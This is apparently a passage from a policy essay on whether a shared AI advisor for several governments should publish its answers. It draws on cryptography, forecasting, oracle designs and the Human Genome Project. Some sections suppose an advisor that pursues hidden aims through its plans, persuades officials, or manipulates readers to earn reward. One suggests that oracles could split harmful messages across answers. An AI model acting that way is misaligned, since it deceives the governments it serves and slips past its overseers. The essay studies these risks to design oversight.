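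The NSA is considering further rules that might require researchers in the AI industry to hold American security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and might give the agency the first look at any significant result. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be legally binding. One of its sources said some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own discoveries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". If seven governments shared an advisor, each could claim that right. If the host state had a rule like the NSA's, it could read another member's answer first and then forbid that member from seeing it.

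Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts secrecy about some findings but opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for decades to break it and failed. If the experts stop, the weaknesses remain, and nobody can assume that only a few American laboratories will find them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but Anthropic and OpenAI cite the same argument in their statement.

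The best reply is that spies cannot steal a discovery that nobody has made. A pause would make sense if the companies could not protect their results and rivals were far behind. The second condition is doubtful. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

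### How soon others find the same thing

Soghoian's objection to pausing research also applies to withholding answers. If attackers will soon find a weakness on their own, secrecy gives the members little protection and keeps defenders from learning about it in the meantime. The time attackers take to find a weakness is partly measurable.

Two 2017 studies reached different estimates of how often someone else finds the same software flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined about 200 flaws from a private collection and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in popular products such as web browsers, and found that 15–20% had a second discoverer within a year. At steady rates, outsiders would find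 about a quarter of the flaws in five years at 5.7% a year and two-thirds at 20%. The studies may differ because the private collection probably contained unusually hard-to-find flaws and more people search popular browsers.

Mathematical secrets have lasted for years too. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, at the British agency GCHQ, invented the method that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently published in 1977 as RSA. Researchers at IBM knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, but kept it secret at the NSA's request. IBM used it to strengthen the cipher it was designing, which gave the public some protection, but didn't explain this, and many people suspected that the cipher had a hidden weakness. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack around 1990.

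All this evidence predates capable AI, which has probably made rediscovery faster. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within a few months, although their statement does not establish that they found the same ones. CIRG also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices, unrelated to Anthropic's. These attacks run on ordinary computers and use a separate mathematical result from OpenAI.

If Chinese laboratories are 90 days behind and look in the same place, they could find the withheld weaknesses before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished replacing their own encryption, and long before most banks and hospitals have. But they might look elsewhere or lack the computing power. The 90-day estimate is too rough to settle whether the companies should publish, but it supports their decision to warn everyone early.

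Defenders may also need more than a warning. An engineer responsible for a satellite that cannot change its encryption needs to know how expensive an attack is before deciding whether to replace the satellite. CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. A list of failed attacks would help engineers choose a replacement, but attackers could use it to avoid repeating them.

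For a shared advisor, repair time would have to be compared with rediscovery time separately for each kind of answer. If a software maker needs six weeks to fix a flaw that others would need two years to find, the members lose little by waiting for the patch. A dangerous virus may have no vaccine to wait for, and then each year of secrecy is worth having even if someone will eventually repeat the discovery. But the scientists most likely to develop a vaccine may work for a member that has never seen the answer.

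## Whether publication makes the answers more reliable

Publishing an answer lets more people check it. If the advisor's plan for rescuing Member A's largest bank contains a mistake, central bankers in six other countries might spot it even if a few tired officials in A's finance ministry miss it. Supporters of an open record also expect readers to catch bias and manipulation, and to notice if the advisor tells different members different things.

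### How many mistakes extra readers catch

In a recent example from mathematics, OpenAI released eleven AI-generated preprints on central problems after reviewing them internally. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an outside checking tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions still held after revision. Outsiders could not have run these checks if OpenAI had not released the papers.

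Adding reviewers may help less if they are all of the same kind. Twelve separate rounds of checks with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found nothing wrong in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places, even though it ran on an older model than some of those checks had used. If seven finance ministries examined an answer with similar AI systems, they could easily all miss the same mistake.

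Human specialists can find errors in expert-level work too, but they don't always agree. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested four AI systems on research-level problems and had two or three mathematicians referee each proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) took the 39 resulting solutions, dropped those from one especially error-prone system, and kept only those the referees agreed on. Of the 16 proofs left, 13 were flawed.

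Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone looks closely. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to search 60 published papers on AI for mistakes. Researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 it flagged, more than four per paper. Most were minor, but people rated 86 as more substantive. The checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers planted.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If seven readers of an open record did equally well, and made their mistakes independently, the results would depend on how many had to object before anyone acted:

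| Rule | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reader, who objects | 44% | 10% |
| Seven readers, at least one objects | 98% | 52% |
| Seven readers, at least two object | 89% | 15% |

Requiring two objections would make seven readers far more useful than one. But if no expert would notice 56% of the mistakes, seven readers would still catch only 44%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-generated research is likely to contain mistakes that experts wouldn't notice, partly because training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges.

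Ordinary readers may do little to improve a strong model's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people recruited online with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Individuals answered 43.5% of the test questions correctly, and taking the majority answer of several people raised this to 49.9%. The model scored 68.9% alone and 69.3% when its answers were combined with the people's. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

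The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Central bankers know much more about banks than these volunteers did, but a shared advisor would also be much better than GPT-5-mini.

A reader who finds a mistake may have reasons to keep quiet about it. All seven members would want to correct a faulty method for protecting wheat, but a rival that noticed a flaw in A's bank rescue might move its own money out of the bank and say nothing.

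### Whether every member gets the same answer

Comparing members' answers could expose a secret loyalty that someone trained into the advisor, but an advisor might also favour some askers without anyone intending it. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in AI agents that make recommendations to individual users. In 325,000 experiments, 8 of 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users than to less wealthy users who made the same request. The largest gaps, for Claude Opus 4.8, were $198 on a flight and $284 a month on health insurance. Some agents did this even when the user had asked for the cheapest option, which a rich traveller's possible preference for a better seat would not explain.

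Removing the asker's name would probably not prevent such differences. Hiding users' finances almost eliminated the gap in flight prices, but hiding their jobs increased GPT-5.5's gap on insurance by 40%, because the model relied more on the remaining financial clues. Finances would be hard to hide from a shared advisor, which would need to know how rich a country was to plan a bank rescue.

An AI model's answer about a dispute between states can depend on the language of the question. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) asked models questions such as whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history. Questions in Korean often produced answers that favoured Korea, while questions in Japanese rarely produced answers that favoured Japan. If a shared advisor behaved like this, two members in a border dispute might each be told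 that it was in the right, and neither would discover the contradiction if the answers were confidential.

Readers from several countries might also notice a bias that affects everyone's answers. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models score the same policies while varying which government supposedly supported them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave substantially lower scores when the supporter was China or Russia than when it was the United States or the European Union. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was the main exception. An official in Beijing would be quick to question the lower scores, which an official in Washington might find reasonable.

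Models sometimes give different people different answers by mistake. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, gave several models factual questions preceded by a sentence about the person asking. An early Claude model's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 40% to 18% when the description was unrelated to the subject. One model refused to tell a self-described safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli. More advanced models varied less. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) found that the internal representation of the facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 stayed stable whoever was asking, and only the model's answers changed.

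Contradictions can expose a mistake even when no reader knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested a chess program that plays better than any person. In some positions, turning or mirroring the board changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69 percentage points. Since this makes no difference to the game, at least one of the two estimates had to be wrong.

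An open record would give members many more answers to compare. One member with 1,000 answers can form about 500,000 pairs, while seven members with 1,000 each can form 24.5 million from their combined answers. However, the answers in most pairs would have nothing in common, and members' circumstances would explain many of the differences in the other pairs. Cryptographic witnesses could confirm that all the members saw the same log.

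Deliberate testing may work better than waiting for contradictions to turn up. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures when they searched for troublesome chess positions as when they sampled at random. The test suggested for disclosure tiers, which changes only the asker's name, could also reveal favouritism in the answers without anyone having to publish a member's real questions.

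Publication might also affect how the advisor answers, if its instructions or training indicated that everyone would read its words. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious, and varied what they told the copies about who was watching. Messages averaged 1,239 characters when the copies were told they had an audience and about 1,200 otherwise. Only one vocabulary comparison showed a significant difference, and the copies argued for the same positions throughout. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), adjusting how strongly models treated a situation as a test changed their behaviour in different directions depending on the model. Neither study gives much reason to expect publication alone to make an advisor more careful.

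### Hidden messages and persuasion

An advisor that acquired its own aims during training could pursue them through its answers. For example, its bank rescue plan might include a step, justified by a plausible technical reason, that puts an AI system in charge of the country's payments. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom point out in *Thinking Inside the Box* that hidden messages are harder to pass if independent experts examine an oracle's answers.

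Publishing an answer also gives the advisor more people it could persuade. Even if a sceptical engineer exposed the step about payments, one convinced minister might be enough to carry it out. Independent experts could do much of the checking by reading each answer first, without exposing every government to the text. Joint inspection could provide this review just as well as an open record could.

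### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publication can also make a correct answer wrong. A prediction is performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. For example, drivers who read that a road will be quiet may fill it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself.

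Suppose A's largest bank has a 2% chance of failing this year if nobody sees a forecast. If the advisor publishes a forecast p, some depositors withdraw their money, and the chance becomes 0.02 + 0.9p. Publishing a forecast of 2% raises the chance to 3.8%. Correcting the forecast to 3.8% raises the chance to 5.4%, and each further correction raises it again. The published forecast is accurate only when p = 0.02 + 0.9p, which gives p = 20%, ten times the chance of failure without a published forecast.

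In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, there is always at least one forecast that would come true. There can be several. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank for which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published. An advisor could publish 10% or 90% and be accurate either way, so its choice would largely decide whether the bank survived.

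Rewarding the advisor for accuracy doesn't solve this. A common method is to penalise the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. For A's bank, the average penalties are:

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 92% | 0.08 |

The advisor would score best by publishing 0%, which is slightly wrong but keeps the bank safe. If the unpublished risk were 8% instead of 2%, it would score best by forecasting certain failure, because the bank would then fail 98% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a forecast between 0% and 100% almost never both gets the best score and matches the event's probability once published. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring methods that bring the best-scoring forecast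 as close as one likes to an accurate one, provided the forecast's influence is limited. No such method exists for questions with more than two possible outcomes.

Publishing every answer would let readers compare past forecasts with events, but the comparison could mislead them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts that influence outcomes can match the observed frequencies perfectly while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Readers might find that a fifth of the banks given a 20% chance of failing had failed, and still not know whether the advisor could tell a weak bank from a strong one.

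If only A's finance ministry saw the forecast, depositors couldn't react to it. The ministry might also change the risk by acting on the forecast, but it would normally make the bank safer. The problem doesn't arise with questions such as how to protect wheat, because publishing the answer doesn't change how a gene works.

### Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs meant to stay safe even if the oracle would manipulate its readers whenever that earned it a higher reward. The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. For A's bank, it would work like this:

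1. The oracle forecasts the chance that the bank will fail this year, and a random draw decides what happens to the forecast.
2. In, say, one case in 100, the system hides the forecast from everyone. A program waits until the end of the year and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.
3. In the other 99 cases, the oracle gets no reward and the system shuts it down. Only then does A read the forecast.

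The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it cannot increase that reward by influencing readers. Its best answer is therefore 2%, the risk when nobody sees a forecast.

This design would not work if the members had to publish every answer. If they published the hidden forecasts at once, depositors would react to them, and the oracle could again improve its score by changing the outcome. If they instead stopped hiding forecasts, the oracle would never receive a reward, so nothing would train it to be accurate. The members could perhaps release the hidden forecasts after the program had scored them, but that would be delayed disclosure, and Armstrong and O'Rourke's design assumes that people never see them.

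The members could publish the other 99 forecasts, but readers would have to remember that these describe what would happen if nobody read them. Once the 2% forecast is public, the true risk is 3.8%. Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same effect in a small experiment. A program forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, and published forecasts partly fulfilled themselves. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the program published a forecast of 6. As training went on, the error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

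Several members sharing such an oracle would have to coordinate. If the system hid A's forecast and Member B then asked the same question, people might read B's answer and change the outcome that determined the reward for A's forecast. The members could avoid this by publishing the questions whose answers were hidden, but news that A had asked about its largest bank might itself start a run.

The low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". People always read the answer, so this design is compatible with an open record. It still has trouble with performative questions, where the answer can affect the outcome. If A asks which of five banks will fail first, naming one may be enough to make it fail. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

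Several such oracles could also split a harmful message between them. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message, which allows 32 possible answers, is safe. Two oracles that each supply five bits can together send any of 1,024 messages, some of which might be harmful. An open record would let the same readers see all seven members' answers, and seven such answers allow more than 34 billion combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose settling the reward for each answer before asking the next question, but this could take a year if the question was whether a bank would fail.

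A list of 32 answers is also too short for most of what governments would want from a shared advisor. A's finance ministry could ask which of several rescue plans was best, but it would have to write the plans itself.

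## Whether members would take their questions to private systems

If a finance ministry has access to a private system (an AI that it or a company runs outside the shared arrangement), it can get advice that no other member will read. It will use the shared advisor only if it values that advisor's better answers more than privacy.

Suppose an answer about rescuing a bank is worth 100 units to Member A if it comes from the shared advisor and 70 if it comes from a private system. If letting the other members read the exchange would do A 40 units of harm, the shared answer is worth only 60 to A overall, so A asks the private system. If the harm would be only 20, the shared answer is worth 80, and A asks the shared advisor. With these figures, A takes a question to the private system whenever revealing it would do A more than 30 units of harm.

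The most sensitive questions therefore leave first. Suppose A has 1,000 questions in a year:

| Kind of question | Number | Cost of being read | What a shared answer leaves A | Where A asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as crop disease | 900 | 5 | 95 | Shared advisor |
| Honest but sensitive, such as a bank rescue | 90 | 40 | 60 | Private system |
| Hostile, such as a plan to attack a currency | 10 | 100 | 0 | Private system |

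The other members might think the arrangement was working because the log would still contain 90% of A's questions, but it would be missing all ten hostile ones.

Members would fairly readily bring their bank questions back to the shared advisor if it were better. If its answers were worth 120 instead of 100, A would keep 80 after others read the answer, which is more than the private system offers. Members with hostile questions would be harder to persuade. In the earlier example, a secret worth 240 units was worth only 10 if the members opened the record after a month, so an attacker would prefer the shared advisor only if its answers were worth more than 24 times as much as private ones. If the record opened at once, an attacker wouldn't prefer the shared advisor however good its answers were.

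A private system also weakens deterrence. If its plan is worth 70% as much as the shared advisor's, A can still gain 168 units by asking privately, so publication reduces A's gain by only 72 of the original 240 units. The difference in quality could still matter, because some plans either work or fail. If only the shared advisor can find one that works, the private system's plan is worth nothing.

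Joint inspection has the same limit, since A will leave once the expected penalty exceeds 72 units. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding a single hostile question, A will leave when the penalty passes 1,440 units, and harsher penalties won't deter it further. But inspection would drive away fewer honest questions. A might lose only 5 units on the bank question, from the risk of a leak, so it would have no reason to take that question elsewhere.

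### Daily release in the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, a public effort by laboratories in six countries to sequence human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. It had to hold its members to a rule of openness and later compete with a company that did not follow it.

In February 1996 the project's leading scientists met in Bermuda and agreed on the Bermuda Principles. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* states that laboratories were to release stretches of sequence as soon as possible, in some centres automatically every day, and to send finished sequence to public databases immediately. One purpose was to stop the large centres from gaining a "privileged position" in using the data. The rule soon came to mean release within 24 hours, whereas an American policy from 1992 had allowed six months.

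*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists who studied a small worm and shared data early to catch errors and avoid duplicating work. Some geneticists objected that a laboratory needs more than a day to check that its machines are working properly. In 1997 some centres were releasing data only every three months, less often than the rule required.

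Germany's research ministry had a conflicting plan. It let scientists keep their data confidential for up to six months, then gave a group of German companies access for three months before the public. In return, the companies paid for an agency to handle patents and licences. In March 1997 two American officials, Francis Collins and Aristides Patrinos, warned the ministry that a country with such restrictions was not really taking part in the project. By early 1998 the ministry had dropped the companies' head start for its DNA sequencing laboratories. It later said it could not trace any patents directly to the policy.

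The warning was credible because the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together funded 90% of the human sequencing. German scientists had no other comparable project to join, so Germany's place in this one was worth more to it than the companies' head start.

The data were public, so exclusion would not have stopped Germans from reading them. The members of a shared advisor could make a stronger threat if its record were open only to members, because a government that took its questions elsewhere could lose access to it. A British gene-mapping programme had a similar rule in the early 1990s, which made scientists who did not share their results wait for its services. But a government could satisfy such a rule by asking the shared advisor many harmless questions while taking its sensitive ones to a private system.

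### A private rival with the public data

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and his partners announced a company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome within three years. The public project's target was 2005. Celera planned to sell access to its database, patent some genes, and release data every three months. When the public project's leaders complained about the delay in releasing data, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

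Some critics wanted the United States to stop paying for work that Celera was offering to do faster and more cheaply. At a congressional hearing in June 1998, Collins replied that Celera's owners could change their minds about releasing anything, and that only the public project was committed to closing the gaps in the sequence. Maxson Jones and colleagues recount that daily release had been controversial among the scientists themselves but became one of the best arguments for continuing the project.

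The project also sped up. The Wellcome Trust gave it more money, and the project's leaders concentrated the work in five large centres and bought the same new machines that Celera used. They decided to produce a rough draft by 2001 and moved the date for the finished sequence from 2005 to 2003. Even so, John Sulston, who led the British work, said the genome "very nearly became privatised", in remarks quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *Dispute over human genome data*.

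Celera could download everything the public project released, but the project could not see Celera's data. In March 2000 Nature reported that the project was considering a contract that would require all users, including Celera, to keep the project's data open. Celera said it had offered to put its own sequence in the public database if nobody used it to compete with the company. It said the project had refused because the project's international agreements allowed no such limit.

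On 26 June 2000, Collins and Venter joined President Clinton at the White House to announce the public project's working draft and Celera's first assembled genome. Myers, Sutton and colleagues, who worked at Celera, explained that the joint announcement followed long discussions about toning down the quarrel. The two teams published their papers at the same time in February 2001.

Celera's paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), combined the company's data with the public project's, which Celera had cut into pieces 550 DNA letters long. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, three leaders of the public project, objected in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that this was not an independent result, because the pieces overlapped evenly and a computer could easily put them back in order. When the three cut up a finished chromosome the same way and reassembled it, half of the reassembled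 sequence lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With the same amount of randomly cut pieces, the figure was below 2,000.

Waterston and colleagues had their own project's reputation to defend, and Celera's scientists rejected the criticism. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) presented an assembly that Celera had made in 2001 from its own sequencing data. Celera may therefore have needed the public data less than its critics thought, but it did use them.

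### What companies paid for two years

Celera limited how others could use its data. Smaglik (2000) reported that publicly funded scientists could download up to a million DNA letters without signing an agreement, while privately funded users had to promise not to commercialise their results or pass on the data. Drug companies that wanted fuller access paid between $5 million and $15 million a year. They knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but according to Venter, they "didn't want to wait for it".

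These prices are a rare measure of what a head start is worth. Two years' access cost a drug company $10 million to $30 million, even though its competitors could buy the same subscription. The figure probably overstates the value of the human sequence alone, since Celera also had data on mice and rats.

At its peak, Celera had about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions as subscribers, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Celera to stop charging for genome data*. In 2005 it closed the service and gave its sequences to the public database. Agres, in *Dueling Databases*, says Celera earned hundreds of millions of dollars from selling access, but Pollack (2005), in *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information*, reported that the company was still losing money.

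In *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, Heidi Williams (2012) measured how Celera's restrictions affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were for a time available only from Celera. Academics could study them freely, but anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one had to negotiate a licence. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

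That comparison could be misleading, because the public project had started with some of the medically important genes. So Williams also followed individual genes over time, and found that research on them increased once they became public. In a third test, she compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with 635 released in 2003. Earlier research on the genes did not predict which group they would be in. The later group remained about a year behind in one measure of what scientists knew about the genes' effects.

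Overall, she estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20–30%. She does not judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. If the company's arrival meant the whole genome was sequenced two years sooner, the gain could easily outweigh the loss on 6% of the genes.

Later work limits how widely the result applies. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, patents had no important effect on later research. A likely reason for the difference is that a patent publishes what it protects, whereas Celera controlled access to its data. This favours giving the member that asked about wheat a patent rather than letting it keep the answer confidential.

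### How an open record helps private systems

Celera lost its monopoly when the Human Genome Project released its sequence openly, because nobody would keep paying for a sequence that anyone could download. But Celera could also use the project's data for free. Publishing the advisor's answers could help a private system's developers in the same way.

A member's private system could read every answer in the log and apply them to facts the member did not want to reveal. For example, the log might contain excellent general advice on rescuing banks, which A's system could adapt to the bank that was failing. If this raised the value of A's private answer from 70 to 85, A would use its private system for any question with a disclosure cost above 15. That would include the question with a disclosure cost of 20, which A asked the joint advisor in the first example.

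Published answers could also improve the private systems. Developers can train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, and a log of superhuman answers would be very good training data for this. Sharing the log only among members would slow outsiders down, but it would not stop a member from training on it.

The genome project is a weaker precedent for hostile questions, because a gene's sequence stays useful when everyone knows it. Its members gave up possible profits by publishing, but they had no data comparable to news of a failing bank. Their staying in the project therefore does not show that finance ministries would stay if every answer were published.

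### Private AI systems in December 2026

The public genome project was well under way when its private rival appeared, but in AI private companies are ahead and the public project does not exist. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased models. Bostrom noted in 2025 that no international organisation ran a frontier AI project, and that such organisations are often slow and may not be able to compete. A shared advisor built from scratch would probably begin with worse answers than its members could buy. Even members with nothing to hide would then go elsewhere, so the founders would need to license a company's best model or hire the company to build one.

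The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. They may still attract more sensitive questions than the strongest commercial models do. A company that answers a government's question on its own computers can usually read it, and the company's home government may be able to demand a copy. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers need not show the question to anyone. For A's bank question, the choice might look like this, with invented numbers:

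| Where A asks | Value of the answer | Cost of being read | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared advisor with an open record | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| A foreign company's best model | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| An open-weight model on A's own computers | 70 | 0 | 70 |

If the company were in A's own country, having its questions read might reduce the benefit to A by only 5, to 85. The United States and China, which have leading AI companies, would therefore be the hardest members to keep.

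Estimates of the gap vary. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped development on its own. The 90-day estimate from Reuters' source is more recent. Both estimates compare countries and do not measure how far an open-weight model would trail a shared advisor.

A six-month lead over private systems would do more to keep members bringing the shared advisor their urgent questions than the ones that can wait. A government facing a bank run cannot wait half a year for a private system to become good enough, so it might accept publication. A government planning to attack a currency can often choose its moment. It could wait until a private system matched the shared advisor's present answers, unless its target had become harder to attack by then.

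### Banning rival systems

Members could try to keep the shared advisor ahead by forbidding competing systems. In a plan from Forethought, MacAskill proposes that members ban all frontier training outside the joint project. Other countries that also stopped frontier training would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI and a share of the profits, while those that refused would be shut out of AI-related trade. The founders would include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because advanced chip production depends on them. They could help ensure that the best chips went only to the project.

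MacAskill also wants the project's training runs to be three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it is far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. He notes that on current trends the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and that spending ten trillion on one project might be politically very difficult. He worries that an international project would be so bureaucratic that it would fall behind its competitors, and that centralising development would reduce innovation.

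A ban on training would not remove the models that already exist. If private answers stayed at 70 while the shared advisor's rose to 200, A would bring its bank question back to the shared advisor, provided that being read did not also become much more harmful to A. An attacker could keep using an old model privately, with nobody else able to read the exchanges. Its plans would fall further behind what the shared advisor could offer, and victims might learn to defend against them, but publishing the shared advisor's answers would not put the attacker's questions in the log.

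Scher and colleagues propose stricter controls in a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. The agreement is meant to prevent superintelligence, so members that wanted a superhuman advisor would have to exempt their own project. Other countries would then have less reason to accept the limit, because they would be giving up something that the members kept.

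The limit would also become less effective as training methods improved. If better methods halved the necessary computing every year, a permitted run in three years could match one that takes 8 × 10²⁴ calculations today, twice as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on AI methods and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, although an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They also expect that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

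Members could ask questions privately even if they fully complied with the agreement's chip rules. The agreement would let people keep using existing AI, even on the 16 H100 chips it permits outside monitored sites. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them. A finance ministry could therefore run the model privately without breaking the rules.

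To prevent that, the members would have to ban private use as well as private training, and search for much smaller groups of chips. Honest governments with a question about a failing bank would then have to reveal it to their rivals or manage without the best advice, and many would probably refuse to join on those terms. Under joint inspection, the members could allow confidential questions to the shared advisor, so an honest government would lose much less from a ban on private systems.
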